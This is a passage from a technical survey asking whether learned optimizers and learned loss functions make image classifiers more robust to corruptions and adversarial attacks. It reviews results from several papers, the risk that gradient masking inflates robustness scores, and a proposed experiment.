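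Changing the training data had a larger effect. Training on images with the seven corruptions greatly lowered the loss with Adam and with both learned rules, and the robust rule with clean images didn't lower it as much. This was true even for frosted glass blur, which wasn't one of the seven. A developer who knows roughly which corruptions to expect would therefore do better to include them in the training images, whether or not they use a learned rule.

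### Lower loss, but perhaps not more correct answers

All of these results are measured in loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose two networks each classify eight of ten noisy images correctly. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on those eight and 0.001 on the other two, so its average loss is 1.39. The second is less confident, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and its average loss is 0.64. A rule that only made networks less confident could therefore look like a rule that made them robust to noise.

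Adam was also at a disadvantage because it ran with a constant learning rate and no regularization, while the learned rule could imitate learning-rate decay and weight decay. Metz and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that dropout or augmentation would improve both Adam and the learned rules. They also describe their experiments as small. They trained each rule for one small network on one dataset and kept the best of three or four outer runs, so the results don't show that such a rule would make any other network robust.

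### A rule trained on adversarial examples

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, wanted to avoid running an attack on every batch, which accounts for most of the added computation in adversarial training. They exposed the learned rule to adversarial examples during outer training, then used it to train new networks without any. If this worked, a developer would need to run attacks only during outer training, which happens once.

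The learned rule is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, with a separate memory for each weight. Gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude, so the rule receives each gradient's sign and one tenth of the natural logarithm of its size. Sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001 become −0.23 and −0.92, which are much easier for a network to handle.

Some experiments used FGSM to attack the images, and others used PGD. On handwritten digits, the learned rule trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units for 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, it trained a small convolutional network for 1,000 steps. The results were plotted as loss on the attacked images.

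With FGSM, networks trained by the learned rule had about the same loss as those trained by Adam, and sometimes a lower one. With PGD on handwritten digits, the gap was smaller than with FGSM. On CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, the rule did better than Adam in every case, but Serban and colleagues call the improvements small.

These curves are weak support for the claim that a rule can pass robustness on to the networks it trains. Gradient masking protects a network most easily against FGSM, so a rule that learns to lower the loss under FGSM could do so by producing networks whose gradients are a poor guide for the attack, a risk Serban and colleagues mention. PGD is a better test, but the gains under it were small. Serban and colleagues report no robust accuracies, and the digit networks had barely begun to train, since 100 steps at 128 images per step cover fewer than half of the 30,000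 images available.

The paper also leaves unclear which images the networks trained on. The text describes clean data, but a caption describes both clean and attacked images. If the setting listed for this stage applies to training rather than to the plotted loss, the networks trained only on attacked images. The same is unclear for the networks trained with Adam. If those trained only on clean images, matching their robustness would be no achievement, because an ordinary network has almost none.

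Results for hand-designed optimizers are another reason for doubt. In Ma and colleagues' tests, neither SGD nor Adam gave networks trained on clean images any real protection against perturbations of size 4/255. A learned rule is more flexible than either, but it uses the same gradients, computed on clean images, which don't directly show how the loss changes when an attacker alters an image.

Even a learned rule that produced robust models might be of limited use. Serban and colleagues note that learned optimizers don't transfer to networks with different activation functions or noticeably different architectures. A developer might therefore have to repeat the outer training, including its attacks, for each kind of network.

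### Learning the attack instead

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, kept the attack in adversarial training but learned a better version of it. Their learned rule changes the image, while an ordinary optimizer still updates the classifier's weights.

They first checked whether a stronger attack would help. They replaced PGD's fixed-size steps with a search that starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. On handwritten digits, this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 87.3% to 88.7%. The search computes the loss many times per step, so it is too slow for regular use.

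A learned attack can choose its steps without that search. Xiong and Hsieh used a recurrent network with only 120 parameters, which processes each pixel value separately:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(u\, g_t + W h_t), \qquad \delta_t = \tanh(v \cdot h_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel value, $h_t$ is a memory of ten numbers, and $\delta_t$ is the change to the pixel. $W$ is a 10 by 10 matrix, and $u$ and $v$ are lists of ten numbers. The network omits the constant terms that such networks normally include, because those would keep changing the pixel after the attack had reached the highest loss and the gradient had vanished.

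The attack and the classifier learn together. On each batch, the attack, a recurrent network, changes every image in ten steps. Training then updates the attack's parameters to raise the loss, with later steps counting more, and updates the classifier's weights to lower it. This attack rule is easier to learn than a rule for a whole training run because it only has to work for ten steps and on one network.

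The table shows CIFAR-10 results at the 8/255 limit. The last column gives accuracy under whichever of five attacks lowered it most, and each figure is the lowest from five runs.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PGD | 81.1% | 40.8% |
| VGG-16 | Learned attack | 81.2% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | TRADES | 78.1% | 45.9% |
| VGG-16 | TRADES with learned attack | 80.8% | 47.2% |
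| WideResNet | PGD | 86.3% | 45.1% |
| WideResNet | Learned attack | 85.9% | 46.0% |
| WideResNet | TRADES | 85.9% | 52.7% |
| WideResNet | TRADES with learned attack | 84.2% | 54.1% |

Training with the learned attack improved robust accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. The attack also performed well when Xiong and Hsieh used it to test networks. On the VGG-16 trained with PGD, ten steps of the learned attack lowered accuracy to 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for ten steps of PGD and 40.8% for a hundred.

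Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gains. When Xiong and Hsieh attacked the VGG-16 networks with adversarial examples made on other networks, the VGG-16 networks trained with the learned attack again did slightly better than their counterparts. These transfer attacks were also less effective than the white-box attacks, as expected if the gradients are informative.

Still, the gains are modest compared with other sources of variation. The five attacks didn't include AutoAttack, which might have lowered the scores by more than the gains, and early stopping alone can add several points. Training with the learned attack also took 2.2 times as long as with PGD and 2.3 times as long as with TRADES. A developer could spend the extra time on more PGD steps or epochs instead, but Xiong and Hsieh didn't test whether this would help as much.

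Earlier learned attacks used convolutional networks, which take in the whole image. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* reports that training with one of these attacks gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than existing adversarial training methods, with less computation. In Xiong and Hsieh's tests, however, a later method of this type produced less robust models than plain PGD training. Its network had about 500,000 parameters, and training took seven times as long per epoch as with their recurrent network.

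A later result suggests that PGD's update rule leaves little room for improvement. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) trained a recurrent network to attack finished models. On four defended CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered robust accuracy by only 0.14 to 0.16 points more than PGD. A fuller version that also chose better starting points beat AutoAttack on all 12 defences tested, which makes it useful for evaluation. But a slightly stronger attack at test time doesn't necessarily produce a more robust network when used in training.

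### Rewarding flat solutions

The outer objective doesn't have to mention noise or attacks. It can reward any property that a trained network should have, such as flatness, which sharpness-aware minimisation also aims for. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize*, added a penalty on curvature:

$$\min_\phi \; L(w_T(\phi)) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w^2 L(w_T(\phi)) \right\|$$

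Here $w_T(\phi)$ denotes the model's weights at the end of inner training, $\nabla_w^2 L$ is the matrix of curvatures of the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Measuring the largest curvature exactly is too slow, and an estimate of the sum of the curvatures worked best. A second version rewards a low loss throughout the neighbourhood of the final weights. It needed about three times as much outer training time and 2.6 times as much memory.

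The penalty applies only during outer training, so a learned rule can later steer a model towards flat regions of the loss without the extra gradients that sharpness-aware minimisation requires. Yang and colleagues report that their rules took about 1.5 times as long as hand-designed optimizers, compared with 1.5 to 2 times for sharpness-aware minimisation.

The rules were trained on handwritten digits and tested on four unfamiliar combinations of network and dataset. The curvature penalty raised test accuracy by up to 31 points on some networks, and on another it raised accuracy from 10%, a complete failure, to more than 95%. The gains were this large mostly because the original learned rules were so unstable. They are also gains in ordinary test accuracy, and flat solutions aren't always robust, so the rules would have to be tested on corrupted or attacked images to show whether they make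 networks more robust.

### Learned optimizers since 2022

Most work on learned optimizers has aimed for speed rather than robustness. The largest effort was Google's *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which was trained on a wide variety of tasks so that developers could use it without tuning anything. On more than 14% of the test tasks, it was over 16 times as fast as Adam with a tuned learning rate. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) reports that outer training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips) and that the user has to specify the length of the training run in advance. VeLO's outer objective was the training loss, which does not reward robustness to distribution shift.

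Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, report that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million weights. Their own rule, Celo2, took only 4.5 hours of outer training on one graphics processor. The inner tasks were tiny: small networks that classified images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Three design choices helped the rule work on much larger models:

- The user sets the learning rate and its schedule, and the rule decides only how the weights should move relative to each other.
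- The program rescales every update to a standard size. For weight matrices, it first applies the step from Muon that makes all patterns in the update equally strong.
- During outer training, the program multiplies each model's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that the rule can't rely on one scale.

Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times as large as the networks in outer training, and outperformed a well-tuned AdamW. On a smaller language model, Celo2 and Muon practically tied when both used the same scaling, with validation losses of 3.3559 and 3.3564.

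Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved the outer training. They argue that starting every inner run from scratch wastes computation on the early steps, which the rule soon learns to handle. Their method, ELO, usually resumes from the point where an earlier run reached its lowest loss. An untrained rule would quickly go wrong from there, so the rule first imitates Adam or Muon and takes over gradually. The version of Celo2 trained this way beat AdamW on every task. It also beat Muon on two smaller language models, but Muon did best on the one with 1.3 billion weights.

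### Are the resulting models robust?

ImageNetV2 seems to be the only shifted test reported for models trained with these newer rules. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Optimizer | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | AdamW | 75.8% | 63.4% | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Celo2 | 75.8% | 63.4% | 12.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 64.0% | 12.1 |
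| ViT-B | AdamW | 74.0% | 61.3% | 12.7 |
| ViT-B | Celo2 | 75.9% | 62.8% | 13.1 |
| ViT-B | Celo2 with ELO | 76.4% | 63.9% | 12.5 |

Every model loses 12 to 13 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, as most ImageNet models do. The learned rules score higher on ImageNetV2 only where they also score higher on ImageNet, so there is no sign of effective robustness. The drop differs between models by about as much as it varies between runs. ImageNetV2 is also a mild shift, and models with the same score on it could perform very differently on foggy images or adversarial inputs.

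A future comparison would have to control for data augmentation. Huang and colleagues found that networks trained with learned rules overfitted with the augmentation that suited AdamW, and did best when each image went through six random operations instead of four. Stronger augmentation can itself raise accuracy on corrupted images, so a learned rule could seem to produce more robust models when the augmentation was responsible.

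*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found that Muon gave better overall results than Adam or SGD on ImageNet-C and on corrupted text. Celo2 uses Muon's treatment of weight matrices, so its models may share this advantage, though this evidence is indirect.

Repeating the original noise experiment with Celo2 would also take little compute. A researcher could replace the clean images in its outer objective with noisy ones, train a new rule within hours, and test it on networks far larger than the one from 2019. But Celo2 leaves the learning rate, its schedule and weight decay to the user, and these settings can affect robustness. Metz and colleagues' rule could adjust all three, so if those adjustments made its models robust, a version of Celo2 trained on noisy images might not reproduce the result.

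## Does taking a learned training rule apart show where robustness comes from?

A researcher who doesn't know what makes a model robust could use a search to tune a flexible training rule, scoring the rule only on the robustness of the models it trains, and then study what the rule does. This works with the one-parameter rule for the two-weight model, where the value of $k$ immediately shows that the search has found gradient descent. Real learned rules have far more parameters and are much harder to interpret.

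An explanation of robustness found this way should pass three tests:

- Someone can describe a mechanism in the rule, such as a schedule or a penalty.
- Removing the mechanism makes the rule's models less robust, by more than their clean accuracy predicts.
- Adding it to a hand-designed optimizer makes that optimizer's models more robust.

Researchers have passed each test with some learned rule, but mostly for speed or ordinary accuracy.

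### Reading a learned optimizer

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed analysis in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. Their rule is a recurrent network that receives one weight's gradient at each step and keeps a memory of earlier gradients. They trained it separately on four tasks: linear regression, a standard test function with a curved valley, a small network that classifies points in a plane, and a convolutional network for handwritten digits. On each task, it had a lower average training loss than tuned versions of momentum, RMSProp and Adam.

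Their first tool is to freeze the rule's memory, feed in different gradients, and record the step each one produces. The numbers in this table are made up to illustrate what to look for.

| Gradient | Step with memory A | Step with memory B | Step with memory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.002 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.004 |
| 100 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

With memory A, the rule has a learning rate of 0.01 but limits the step for very large gradients, which is gradient clipping. Memory B shifts every step by −0.03, so the weight keeps moving even when the gradient is zero, as with momentum. Memory C cuts the learning rate to a fifth.

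The second tool shows how the memory changes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for states where the memory stays constant as long as the gradient is zero. Near such a state, the memory splits into independent parts, and each part $v$ follows

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + \alpha g_t + \text{constant}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient. Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum, with $\beta$ setting how long the rule remembers a gradient and $\alpha$ acting as a learning rate. In one rule for linear regression, a single part did nearly all the work, and its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ matched the best hand-tuned values. Running that part alone reproduced the full rule's behaviour almost exactly. This is good evidence that they had found the mechanism.

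The rules also clipped gradients, more strongly on some tasks than on others, and lowered the learning rate after large gradients. Two of the four rules followed a schedule that raised the learning rate and then lowered it. The rule for handwritten digits used different learning rates for different layers, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation, since the rule may respond to something else that varies between layers. They also say they don't fully understand how the mechanisms work together.

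None of this explains robustness, because the outer objective was the training loss. Metz and colleagues did score a rule on noisy images, but they didn't analyse how it works. The first tool could show how that rule's steps depend on the gradient, the weight's value and the step number. The second would reveal little about the rule's memory, which consists of running averages its designers chose.

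### A loss that pushes back against confidence

A learned loss can be easier to interpret than a learned optimizer. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, 2021) analyses TaylorGLO, a method that represents the loss as a polynomial with eight adjustable numbers. An evolutionary search trains a network briefly with each candidate loss and favours those that give high validation accuracy.

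The loss affects a weight $\theta_j$ only through one factor per class, $\gamma_k$:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma_k \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of classes and $h_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the effect of training depends on how much larger $\gamma$ is for the correct class than for the wrong ones. Training moves the network towards the correct answer if this difference is positive and away from it if the difference is negative. The table compares cross-entropy with a loss that TaylorGLO evolved for CIFAR-10, using the published coefficients for that loss and assuming that the nine wrong classes are equally likely.

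| Probability of the correct class | Difference, cross-entropy | Difference, evolved loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +20.0 | +8.7 |
| 10% | +10.0 | +1.3 |
| 50% | +2.0 | −59.8 |
| 99% | +1.0 | −139.6 |

Cross-entropy always pushes the network to be more confident in the correct label, but the evolved loss starts to penalize that confidence early. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen saw the same change when they followed individual images through a training run. The loss first pulled the network towards the correct label on every image, and later pushed it away on most of them.

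Label smoothing, a common way to reduce overfitting, has a similar effect. It replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{n}$$

and gives each wrong class a target of $s/n$. With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, the network should give the correct class 91% and every other class 1%, so at 99% the loss pushes it back. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen prove that for any TaylorGLO loss and any amount of smoothing, another TaylorGLO loss has the same effect without explicit smoothing. The proof shows that the search could find label smoothing, not that it did.

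### Did the evolved loss make networks robust?

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen attacked two kinds of CIFAR-10 network with FGSM. Networks trained with evolved losses were more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy at every attack strength, although the search had selected losses only for clean accuracy. When the researchers evolved new losses for accuracy under FGSM, the networks did better still.

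FGSM takes a single step, so gradient masking could explain both results. Label smoothing shows how large the resulting error in measured robustness can be. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images with $s = 0.9$, which sets a target of 19% for the correct class and 9% for each of the others. The table compares this network with an adversarially trained one at the 8/255 limit.

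| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| FGSM | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD aimed at different wrong classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD from more varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |

Under FGSM and ordinary PGD, the smoothed network looks much more robust than the adversarially trained one, but an attack with better starting points defeats it almost completely. In the second and third rows, a one-step attack does more damage than a 20-step one, which is already a warning sign. Fu and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fool the smoothed one.

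The evolved loss in the earlier table may have the same weakness. It stops raising the correct class's probability and starts lowering it at about 10.9%, a target that label smoothing would need $s = 0.99$ to match. In Fu and colleagues' tests, apparent robustness to PGD became substantial once $s$ exceeded 0.3 and peaked at 0.9. Gradient masking therefore probably explains at least part of the FGSM results, and evolving a loss directly for FGSM accuracy selects for masking even more. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would settle the question.

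*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) instead argues that label smoothing makes models more robust, at least against gradient-based attacks, because the scores of different classes then change at more similar rates as the image changes. But label smoothing also shrinks the correct class's lead, and scaling down all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which images fool the network. Masking can affect adversarial training too. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), a method that combines FGSM training with label smoothing and a wider random start produces inflated robustness scores.

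Gonzalez and Miikkulainen attribute the robustness to flatter minima. They plotted networks' accuracy as the weights moved along a random direction, and accuracy fell most slowly for the network trained with a loss function evolved under FGSM attacks. This is a correlation in a single architecture, and they didn't test whether flattening minima by other means also improves robustness.

### What learned losses learn

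Flatness doesn't fully explain the gains in ordinary accuracy either. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) compared cross-entropy with four kinds of learned loss. The learned losses tended to give flatter solutions than cross-entropy on one CIFAR-10 network. On another, AlexNet, all four lowered test error even though some gave sharper solutions.

Raymond also tested whether learned losses help only by changing the learning rate, since doubling a loss has the same effect on SGD as doubling the learning rate. The learned loss had a small but consistent lead over cross-entropy at a well-chosen learning rate, and a misleadingly larger one at a badly chosen rate. Any study of robust losses needs the same control, because the learning rate alone can change how a network responds to attacks.

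Several of the losses that Raymond's search found simplify to

$$L = \phi_0 \left| \ln(\phi_1 p) \right|$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. With $\phi_0 = \phi_1 = 1$, this is cross-entropy. With $\phi_1 = 1.1$, the loss is 0.60 at a probability of 50%, zero at 91%, and 0.09 at 99%, so it discourages confidence above 91%, much as label smoothing does with $s = 0.1$ and ten classes. Raymond shows that the two behave alike at the start of training and near zero training error, but not in between.

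This finding led to a hand-designed loss that reuses the learned rule's mechanism. The new loss approximates label smoothing but needs only the correct class's probability, so it is faster to compute when there are many classes. The result concerns ordinary regularisation, however, and Fu and colleagues' experiment shows why we shouldn't assume that it also brings robustness.

### Knock-outs and knock-ins

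*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searches over whole learning programs, including the model, its starting weights and the update rule. The programs are built from basic mathematical operations by an evolutionary search that changes them at random and keeps the better ones. Each task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart.

To see whether evolution adapts a program to its task, Real and colleagues started from a working two-layer network and changed the training conditions:

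| Condition | What evolved | Runs where it appeared | Control runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 epochs instead of 100 | A falling learning rate | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Scarce data therefore led the search to add noise, a known way to reduce overfitting. The control runs matter because a single evolved program could contain noise by chance.

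Real and colleagues' method for interpreting programs is a good model for research on robustness. They looked for pieces of code that kept appearing in independent runs, then removed them from the evolved programs (knock-outs) and inserted them into simpler ones (knock-ins) to see whether they helped. In a separate search that started with empty programs, the best program added noise to its inputs and summed its weights over training, which for classification is equivalent to averaging them. Both techniques resemble methods that can improve robustness, but Real and colleagues measured only accuracy on ordinary images.

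### Why a readable rule may not be enough

A search for robustness may lead only to known regularisers. If weight decay and a falling learning rate explained the advantage of Metz and colleagues' rule over Adam, a developer could get the same benefit by tuning Adam's weight decay and learning-rate schedule on noisy validation images. That finding would be useful, but it wouldn't reveal a new source of robustness.

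Learned rules can also overfit the tasks they were trained on. When Real and colleagues searched with only one regression task, evolution produced a program with the solution's weights written directly into it. With 100 tasks, the program had to learn the weights instead. Even then, a program may compute its learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happens to have a suitable value on the training tasks, and finding such coincidences took the researchers time-consuming manual work.

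Raymond saw a similar problem when training the same networks on CIFAR-100 with losses learned on CIFAR-10. Raymond's own method lowered one network's error from 24.7% to 23.3% but raised another's from 30.3% to 31.2%. A TaylorGLO loss raised a third network's error from 28.3% to 41.9%. A mechanism that makes models robust on one dataset may be just as specific to that dataset.

The hardest problem is that understanding a training rule doesn't explain what a model learns from it. SGD's rule fits on one line, but to explain why networks trained with SGD handle noise better than those trained with Adam, Ma and colleagues had to study which image frequencies the networks respond to. The explanation for the two-weight model also depends on both the data and the rule.

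### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have taken a rule trained for robustness through all three tests. A good experiment would go as follows:

1. Train several rules on clean validation images and several on noisy or attacked ones, with the same starting parameters, tasks and amount of computation.
2. Compare how the two groups behave, and keep only the differences that recur across runs.
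3. Replace each suspected mechanism in the robust rules with its counterpart from the clean ones, retune the learning rate, and measure what happens.
4. Add the mechanism to SGD or Adam, and test the resulting models on new architectures, on corruptions that played no part in the search, and under AutoAttack.

Suppose models trained with the robust rule and the clean rule both reach 90% accuracy on clean images, but the robust rule's models get 70% of noisy images right and the clean rule's models get 60%. If giving the robust rule the clean rule's schedule lowers its noisy accuracy to 62% and leaves its clean accuracy at 90%, the schedule accounts for most of the gap. If its clean accuracy also falls to 80%, the swap may only have made training worse.

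Parts of this experiment have been done. Metz and colleagues learned one rule for robustness and another for clean accuracy, but compared only the models the rules trained. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen evolved losses with and without FGSM, each defined by a few numbers, but analysed in detail only a loss evolved for clean accuracy.

Serban and colleagues also compared two learned rules, one trained with adversarial examples and one trained only on normal images. The second did significantly worse at training networks on attacked images. Its own training had included no gradients from attacked images, and it may simply have handled them badly, so the comparison doesn't show that the first rule had learned a mechanism for robustness.

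Starting with learned losses would take the least compute. In Raymond's tests, one TaylorGLO search on a small CIFAR-10 network took about 4.6 hours on a single graphics processor, so five searches for each objective would take about two days. Scoring the candidates with a strong attack would take longer, but the attack would have to run only on validation images, since the networks would still train on clean ones.
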